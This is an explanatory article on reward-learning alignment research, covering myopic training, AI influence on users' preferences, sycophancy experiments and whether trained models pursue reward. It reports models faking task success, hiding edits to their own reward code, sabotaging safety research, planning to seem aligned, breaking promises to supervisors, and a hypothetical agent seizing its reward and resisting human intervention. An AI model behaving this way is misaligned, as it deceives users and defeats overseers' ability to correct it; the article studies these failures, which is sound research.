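Agents trained with MONA miss strategies that people can't see the point of, including good ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of the move in advance, so such an agent would be unlikely to learn it.

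The agent can still surpass its overseer. If approval equals the value an expert could achieve after each action, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert in every state. If approval is based on the best possible policy instead, the resulting policy is optimal. Both results assume that the overseer's estimates are accurate, which is hard to achieve on the tasks where people most need help. In Camera Dropbox, noisy approval still worked, but the agent had to plan more steps ahead, and when it planned too far ahead, it blocked the camera again.

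In early 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first. They expected MONA to become useful once agents could hide misbehavior from monitors or do serious harm before anyone noticed.

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. An agent also has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. Decoupled approval addresses part of this problem, because an agent gains nothing on average from an action that corrupts feedback while it is being carried out, provided the corruption affects all questions equally. Short-sighted training also cannot rule out that an agent happens to learn the first half of a harmful plan because that half is rewarded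 immediately.

Approval has to reflect whether an action seems good to the overseer, rather than how it turns out. In the loan application task, the researchers tried having a separate, frozen copy of the model finish the task after each action and using the result as approval. The hidden use of nationality returned. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy's decision. The safest form of approval rewards an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. At the other extreme, an overseer who watches the whole episode and passes the final reward back to each action recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

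Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test learned approval. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behavior, another predicted whether it belonged to the camera-blocking strategy, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

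Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most setups only once. The agent could barely do the task, so it had little opportunity to cheat, and the absence of camera-blocking is weak evidence of safety. With longer training, it might have learned to do the task, block the camera, or both.

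## Users whose preferences the agent can change

Decoupled feedback and short-sighted training remove reasons for an agent to corrupt the feedback people give it. Like most earlier proposals, they assume that the feedback reflects a single intended reward function that stays fixed, as the parameter θ does in CIRL. But people's preferences change, and an agent that talks to someone every day may be one of the causes. If the agent can change what the user wants, its actions affect θ, and the argument that it gains nothing by altering its reward function fails.

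### Reports, beliefs and wants

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland, which changes a belief. It might pressure them into the view that economic needs should come first, which changes what they want. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which changes only what they report.

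The intended reward function stays the same if the person gives a false report or holds a false belief. An agent with a good human model can discount the false report, and a person with the false belief still cares about forests but is wrong about this one. If the person stops caring about forests, the intended reward function itself changes, and even a perfect human model will lead the agent only to the new one.

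Persuasion often works through beliefs. If the assistant truthfully says that endangered species live in the forest, the person may turn against the project without changing their values. A lie could work in the same way, so knowing that a belief changed isn't enough to tell whether the influence was legitimate. Education can change both beliefs and wants. Someone who takes a course on jazz learns what to listen for and may come to love music that used to bore them. Few people would call that manipulation, even though the teacher hoped for the change.

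Addiction is harder to classify. A smoker sincerely wants a cigarette and may have no false beliefs about smoking, so their preferences seem to have changed. But one could also say that the smoker always preferred to avoid discomfort, and only their body has changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, raise the same doubt about someone who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another. Many smokers also wish they didn't want cigarettes, which a record of their purchases would not show.

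Current reward-learning methods don't separate these kinds of change. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a single variable, "cognitive state", for everything about a person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.

### A model in which the reward function changes

Their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) lets this cognitive state, θ, change from step to step. The transition function becomes

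*T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),*

so an action can affect both the environment and the person. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), and two of these functions may score the same step differently. If no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is normatively ambiguous, and designers have to decide which function should score which step.

Even if the state includes the user's preferences, θ, designers must still choose which preferences to use to evaluate each step. They could use the preferences the user has now, those the user will have a moment later or those the user had last year. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process.

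Under the paper's definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes θ develop differently from how it would if the agent did nothing. This definition is broader than that of an instrumental goal in a causal influence diagram because it also includes side effects that bring the agent no reward.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being left alone at −100 and being shown the theories at 100. The table covers three steps, starting with the original Bob, and applies each of the eight notions of alignment that they compare.

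| Notion of alignment | Leave Bob alone | Show him the theories every time | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time: his function at each step scores that step | 30 | 100 | Show |
| Final: his function at the end scores everything | 30 | 300 | Show |
| Initial: his function at the start scores everything | 30 | −300 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts: the functions he would have had without the agent | 30 | −300 | Leave alone |
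| Constrained real-time: like real-time, but the agent may not change how his function develops | 30 | Not allowed | Leave alone |
| Myopic: only the next step counts | 10 | −100 | Leave alone |
| Privileged: one function that the designers pick, here the original Bob's | 30 | −300 | Leave alone |
| Unambiguous desirability: no function he could have may rate the plan below inaction | 30 for the original Bob, −300 for the conspiracy theorist | −300 and 300 | Leave alone |

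Under the real-time objective, the first exposure gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives 100. Over two steps these total 0, while leaving Bob alone gives 20, so the system converts him only if there are at least three steps. Under the final objective, converting him is optimal even if there is only one step, because Bob, by then a conspiracy theorist, scores his own conversion at 100.

Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time use something like the real-time objective, and training language models on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to the final one. Training a reward model once and then optimizing it resembles the initial objective. A system with that objective leaves the original Bob alone, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned his preferences, it keeps him that way, and if he abandoned those beliefs, it would lead him back to them.

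The objectives that protect Bob give bad results in other examples. In one that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Under the initial, natural-shifts and myopic objectives, the system steers him into poetry, where he rates each step at −10. Under the same three objectives, it recommends clickbait to a reader who enjoys it at first and then loses trust in the site. A system that looks further ahead would mostly avoid clickbait, and YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But looking further ahead also makes converting Bob worthwhile, so no planning horizon is safe in general.

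Only constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability avoid clearly bad influence on Bob, Derek and the reader, mostly by recommending inaction. Inaction looks less attractive for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while tired but welcomes once she has energy. The numbers in her example are exactly the same as in Bob's, so under both objectives the trainer doesn't nudge her and she stays on the couch.

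### How strong the argument is

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can restrict an agent to help that is unambiguously good, which often produces an agent that does nothing, or they can judge which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. Full knowledge of people's reward functions wouldn't remove the problem, since it arises in a model that already assumes such knowledge.

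The examples show that each of the eight objectives can lead to bad influence or excessive caution. They don't rule out a ninth objective that does better. Because their payoffs are invented, they also can't show how often real systems would face such conflicts. Carroll and colleagues say only that a straightforward solution may not exist.

Bob's and Diana's situations are mathematically identical, so any objective that uses only the model must treat them alike. If converting Bob is manipulation and nudging Diana is help, no such objective gets both right. This argument is valid, but it depends on the model leaving out whether the conspiracy theories are false and whether Diana signed up for the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept this and reply that designers could never elicit everything relevant in practice. That is probably true, but it makes this an argument about practical difficulty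 rather than a limit on what any objective could achieve.

A defender of the real-time objective might say that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off converted. This assumes that rewards add up over time and that Bob uses the same scale before and after conversion. One could reply that if conversion is so bad, the original Bob should rate it lower. To prevent conversion, he would have to score the first exposure below −170 over three steps and below −8,900 over 100 steps. But then the conspiracy theorist he becomes could raise his own scores in return, and neither would have a reason to stop.

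Carroll and colleagues' definition of unambiguous desirability is cautious partly because it gives a veto to every version of the person that the agent could bring about, including versions that would exist only after manipulation. If a trainer could talk Diana into despising exercise, that hypothetical Diana could block a plan that the actual Diana would welcome. Excluding manipulated selves would make the rule less cautious, but designers would first have to define manipulation.

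### Training on simulated users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when users' approval is its reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. It held conversations of one or two turns with users simulated by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual ratings instead of comparisons, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

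| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user trying the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user toward it |
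| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, every simulated user rewarded them, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some therapy users susceptible, with backgrounds that implied they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. When just 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else set the susceptible users apart.

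The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to influence feedback, but weaker evidence that it can teach a model to change what people want. The false booking confirmations changed users' beliefs, and the political flattery won approval by appealing to opinions they already held. The advice setting comes closest to a change in preferences, but the researchers decided in advance that users would enjoy the risky action, and they call that setup unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which would give a model more time to influence someone, but training was too unstable to produce more harm than the short conversations did.

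Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety data into training, had little effect on the harmful therapy advice, even when the safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. The second used GPT-4o-mini to identify harmful conversations and remove them from training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

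Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too much, often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the trained model's scores on these tests and on a toxicity test were no different from the original model's. Training on safety data improved the scores without fixing the therapy advice, so the model looked safer than it was. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

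The obvious weakness is that no real people took part. The 2% result makes this less serious, because it requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers.

### Evidence from deployed assistants

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

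In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people later resent, but not in Bob's case, because he is satisfied as a conspiracy theorist.

Sharma and colleagues used an automated classifier to look for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. This was usually because Claude flatteringly agreed with something the user already suspected, such as a plot against them. Claude rarely made things up outright. Most of these users actively sought the validation.

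In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words or judgments in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Many of these users expressed regret, for instance about messages the assistant had written for them. Users can therefore use ratings to penalize influence they notice and regret, but not influence that leaves them convinced.

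These data support an assumption that Williams and colleagues had to make, that some real users reward harmful validation. They don't show that training on approval caused the model's behavior, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more critical answer. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't reliably discourage such behavior on 360 artificial prompts that Sharma and colleagues had chosen to provoke it.

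Other research suggests the same. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study of personal advice in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimizing language models for well-being, describes reports in which users were afraid or unsure about what they were experiencing and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation.

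But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that language models revise their answers in response to any new information in the conversation, and give a user's unsupported claims too much weight, so sycophancy may not be specifically about pleasing the user. When a prompt contained both the user's belief and a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models more often sided with the source. If the paper is right, training a model to resist its users may also make it resist information it should accept. Training on approval could still strengthen sycophancy, as OpenAI suspects it did.

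### Limiting influence on preferences

One way to limit influence is to restrict how far an agent may move people's preferences from a baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares the preferences expected under the agent's policy with those expected under a reference policy, and caps both the total difference over a period and the shift in any single step. With both caps at zero, this is close to Carroll and colleagues' constrained real-time reward, and higher caps let the agent do more.

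However, the caps depend only on how far preferences move, so they treat a new love of jazz like a new addiction if both changes are equally large. Designers also have to choose the baseline, and the paper acknowledges that a suitable one depends on a person's culture and stage of development. Once someone has used AI for years, it is harder to say how their preferences would have developed without it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that people are likely to trust an assistant more if it follows their values closely, which gives it more influence over those values. Such an assistant may also acquire a hidden incentive to make its users' preferences more predictable.

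Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives restrict the agent's motive instead of the amount of change. They are meant for "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1. A short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay where they are whatever it does. Pushing then appears useless, so the agent takes the long route.

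But if the person falls into the river by accident, this agent takes the short route. Similarly, a recommender system with this objective would have no reason to get users hooked on a topic, but would keep serving it to anyone already hooked. It can also change people unintentionally, as in the simulation where users' interests drifted even under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues classify the approach under natural shifts, which pushed Derek into poetry. Where changing people is the purpose, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot, the objective removes a motive designers want the agent to have. Designers also have to decide which parts of a person are delicate, which is a moral question, and find some way to observe them.

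The third proposal is to ask people what they want their preferences to be. Bob would refuse to become a conspiracy theorist, while Diana might well choose to become someone who enjoys exercise, so their answers could distinguish two cases that are identical in the model. The smoker could ask for help in wanting fewer cigarettes. Carroll and colleagues use reward functions that can express such wishes only indirectly, and they suggest letting people evaluate the change from one reward function to another.

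But an agent may be able to influence these wishes too. In the example, Bob the conspiracy theorist wants the system to keep showing him the theories even if he stops believing them. Similarly, most of the users Sharma and colleagues found acting on distorted beliefs expressed no regret. Relying on what people would want if they were fully informed and unbiased avoids this problem in theory, but nobody can be put in that position to find out.

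Asking users what they want before the agent has influenced them seems safer, but it can hold them to views they have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She may have decided on reflection that the rule was too strict. Or the assistant may have learned that soothing her worries about her health made her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. Her request would be the same in both cases, so someone would have to check what the assistant had been telling her in the meantime to find out which had happened.

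## Whether trained systems pursue the reward they were taught

An assistant that has learned to soothe Alice may be aiming to keep her satisfied, or it may just have a habit of reassuring people. Most of the earlier results describe an agent that maximizes a stated objective, so they don't cover the case where it only has a habit. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters until its behavior earns a high reward, not by installing an objective in it. The trained network may pursue the intended task, the reward itself, something else that correlated with both in training, or nothing in particular.

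### The reward-result gap

Leike and colleagues define the reward-result gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the trained agent's behavior. Put simply, the agent received one reward in training and now seems to be optimizing another. A gap can arise because rewards are too rare, training stops early, the agent explores too little or its surroundings change.

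Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both aims lead to the same behavior in those levels, so even perfect inverse reinforcement learning could not tell them apart there. To measure the gap between the intended aim and the learned one, developers need a situation in which the possible aims call for different actions.

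Agents can also miss the behavior that would earn the most reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes small agents that earned reward for keeping simulated needs satisfied. When the researchers added an action that reset those needs with little penalty, the agents learned to use it and stopped solving their task, even though solving it would have earned the most reward. The researchers then used an automated search to find a better reward function, but an agent retrained on it with a reset action that carried no penalty did worse than one trained on the task reward alone. A theorem about agents that maximize reward doesn't predict how the first agents behaved, because they weren't maximizing it.

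Everitt and Hutter set this problem aside. They call any agent that optimizes a reward signal a reinforcement learning agent, and they write in the journal version of their work that their focus is "solely on outer alignment". Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers want, while inner alignment means that the trained model pursues the training objective. Their causal diagrams therefore show which influences would bring an agent more reward, not whether training will produce a system that seeks them.

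### The case that reward becomes the goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from reward will probably take control of the reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has observed fits two hypotheses: its goal is a high number on the box, or its goal is a high number in front of the camera. The argument needs six premises:

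1. The agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, so it will think of both.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and it runs an experiment when the information is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong initial bias toward the hypothesis that its designers intend.
4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses is cheap. The agent can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.
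5. If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible, so people are unlikely to stop it.

Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent considers both hypotheses equally likely, and 1,000 steps remain. If the reward depends on what the camera sees, the paper raises it by 0.4 per step, or about 400 in total. If the reward depends on the number on the box, the agent loses at most 0.6 by using one step for the test. The expected gain from testing is therefore about 200. The result will also support the camera hypothesis, because the camera does supply the reward.

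The agent then has a reason to protect the paper. If it expects a reward of 1 for each of another million steps, and nothing once people intervene, then reducing the risk of intervention by a tenth of a percentage point raises its expected total reward by 1,000. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar failure in approximate solutions to assistance games, in which the agent interferes with its evidence about what a person wants.

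The best reply is that the second and third premises describe an agent that keeps a list of hypotheses about its goal and plans for the average of them, and a trained network may not work this way. The agent in the coin game had learned to run to the right, without any theory of what its reward meant. Training can also create the strong bias that the third premise excludes. If a network has spent thousands of episodes improving the world to raise the number on the box, it may have come to pursue those improvements themselves. It would then have no more reason to use the paper than an agent that plans with its present reward function has to use a parameter tile.

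This reply limits the scope of the argument but doesn't refute it. The argument is still strong for a system that reasons about where its reward comes from and plans to get more of it. The first four premises are mostly true of such a system by definition, so people would be relying on the last two being false.

### The case that reward only shapes behavior

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning will probably not come to value reward above all else. The argument can be set out in four steps:

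1. In training, reward is an input to the update rule. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and the network doesn't need to observe the number or have any concept of it.
2. An update can strengthen only what the network actually did.
3. Early in training, the network earns reward by doing parts of its task, not by thinking about reward. Training therefore strengthens motives and habits connected with the task.
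4. When the system later becomes able to plan, it judges plans by the aims it already has. If it foresees that seizing its reward would replace those aims, it has a reason not to do so.

The policy-gradient rule from the proof of decoupled approval illustrates the first two steps, because it uses the reward only to scale each change in the parameters. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance per episode of discovering how to control its reward has only about a 1% chance of doing so in 10,000 episodes. Until it does, the size of the reward it could get that way does not affect training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motivations, by which it means features that guide a model's behavior, not felt desires. The reward function evaluates only the motivations that the model tries out.

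The strongest answer to Turner is to accept the first two steps and dispute the third. Before their first reward, language models have already been trained on text about reinforcement learning, tests and graders, so their early behavior isn't random and may include reasoning about the grader. If that reasoning helps them score well, the process Turner describes will strengthen it.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 1% of attempts. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time, and the others succeed 60% of the time. Developers repeatedly train the model to reproduce its successful attempts. Each round multiplies the odds of reasoning about the grader by 80/60, or 4/3. After 16 rounds the odds have grown about a hundredfold, and the model reasons about the grader in half of its attempts. If the reasoning gave no advantage, its share of attempts would stay at 1%.

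The disagreement is therefore about how often a model considers its reward and how much doing so improves its score. Neither argument settles these questions, because the answers depend on the model and the training tasks.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously several similar motivations that are about as plausible or more so. These motivations carry different risks, and because a model could have one of them, showing that it doesn't seek reward wouldn't show that it pursues what its developers intended.

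### From flattery to editing the reward

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote their own reward function. In the first training task, a model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics. In a later task, it could change a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete. The final task gave the model access to the code that computed its reward.

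The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model that had not trained on the earlier tasks never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

This experiment shows that gaming can generalize to tampering, but not that the model had adopted reward as its goal. A model that had learned to change whatever files recorded its performance would have done the same. The low rate of tampering suggests a tendency that only sometimes appeared. The model was also much weaker than those of 2026.

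MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used more realistic training in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training that allowed such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included plans to appear better aligned than it was.

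Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It cheated about as much as before, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

That result makes it harder to argue that a model's aims can be predicted from its rewards alone, because both versions earned reward for the same cheating, yet only one became broadly harmful. It is consistent with Turner's view that an update strengthens whatever led to the action, which may differ when the model has permission to cheat. Sabotaging safety research also didn't raise the model's score on a programming task, so a simple desire for reward doesn't explain the sabotage.

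### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims to help whenever helping earns the highest score. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers models that pursue the grader's approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other goal.

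They couldn't simply put the grader's preferences in a prompt, because models often recognize such statements as a test. Instead, they trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the preferences were facts about the world. In one set of documents, graders preferred a certain programming style and users preferred the alternative. A second copy of the model trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure was

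*grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it.*

If a model uses the style 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap would be −40 for a model that follows users instead and 0 for one that ignores both. The conflict between grader and users is essential because, in early trials without it, a model that learned of one party's preference often assumed that others shared it, so its behavior didn't show whom it was trying to please.

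Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always favored the party the model had learned to please. They also checked a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its grader gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

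They then applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's model o3, which are versions saved at different stages of training. The training run targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly favored the grader over users and developers. Their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The documents described the grader as rewarding completion and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, or the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises, from about 300 samples each:

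| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewarded completion hardly changed its behavior, but documents describing one that rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The experiment therefore shows that the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward, not that documents about a grader turned an honest model into a dishonest one.

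This is the most direct evidence so far against a strong reading of Turner, that trained systems don't pursue reward at all. Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic, which found that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was helping it score well.

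The results don't establish how common reward-seeking is. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, most of the tasks involved programming, and a model may seek reward in one setting but not another. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favored one party. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a failed attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always increase reward-seeking enough for this method to detect.

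### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

One possible reason for such differences is the variety of the training tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

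Training on a wider variety of environments can favor reward-seeking over habits that work in only one of them. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 10,000 training attempts. In a single environment, all of them can strengthen a habit that works only there. Spread evenly over 1,000 environments, only ten attempts can strengthen each such habit, while all 10,000 can strengthen a strategy of working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if there is enough variety. The rarer it is at first, the more variety it needs, and the boundary is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

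But doing what the user wants is a general strategy too. Varied environments favor it over narrow habits for the same reason, and it earns as much as reward-seeking wherever the grader is accurate. If graders reward the wrong behavior in 20 of the 1,000 environments, reward-seeking scores higher only in those 20. Reward-seeking may still start out more common or be easier to learn. Correcting the 20 faulty graders would remove its advantage in score, but it wouldn't remove reward-seeking that a model had already learned, because the two strategies would then earn the same reward.

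### What this means for the proposals

Some systems, such as the ReQueST agent and AssistanceZero, keep their objective as a separate part of the program. An agent that plans with its current reward function could work the same way. These systems can still have a reward-result gap if their predictions are wrong or their search is poor, but designers can inspect and replace the function that scores the plans.

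Indifference methods, counterfactual rewards and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) assume an agent that chooses actions to maximize the objective its designers gave it. A language model trained with policy gradients has no separate part that does this, so the methods' guarantees hold only if training produces a model that adopts the intended objective. If the model has instead formed a habit of resisting interruptions, for example, a corrective reward won't change that habit until further training does. If the model pursues whatever score its grader records, it may gain by falsifying the corrective reward.

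CIRL has the same difficulty. A model trained in an assistance game could learn to satisfy whatever computes the reward in training, rather than to care about the intended reward function θ. The late o3 checkpoint shows what this might look like, since whether it kept a promise to its supervisor depended on the grader.

Whether a trained model adopts reward as its goal matters differently for reward modeling. A more accurate reward model rewards behavior closer to what was intended, which helps whether or not the trained model seeks reward. But a reward-seeking model may behave well only while it believes a grader is present, and training against its mistakes may just teach it more about what the grader checks.

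Analyzing incentives is still useful even if trained systems don't pursue reward, because training reinforces any influence they happen to exert that raises the reward. The chatbot that learned to encourage susceptible users' harmful desires didn't need to have approval as its goal. Removing the path from influence to reward prevents this reinforcement, whatever the system's goal is.

Decoupled approval and MONA's short-sighted training both act on what training reinforces. The proof for decoupled approval assumes nothing about the policy's goals, so Turner's argument doesn't undermine it. But the proof covers only what training reinforces, and a model can learn to take approved actions because they win approval. If such a model understood how its feedback worked, it could also gain by corrupting the feedback on only certain actions, which the proof assumes does not happen.
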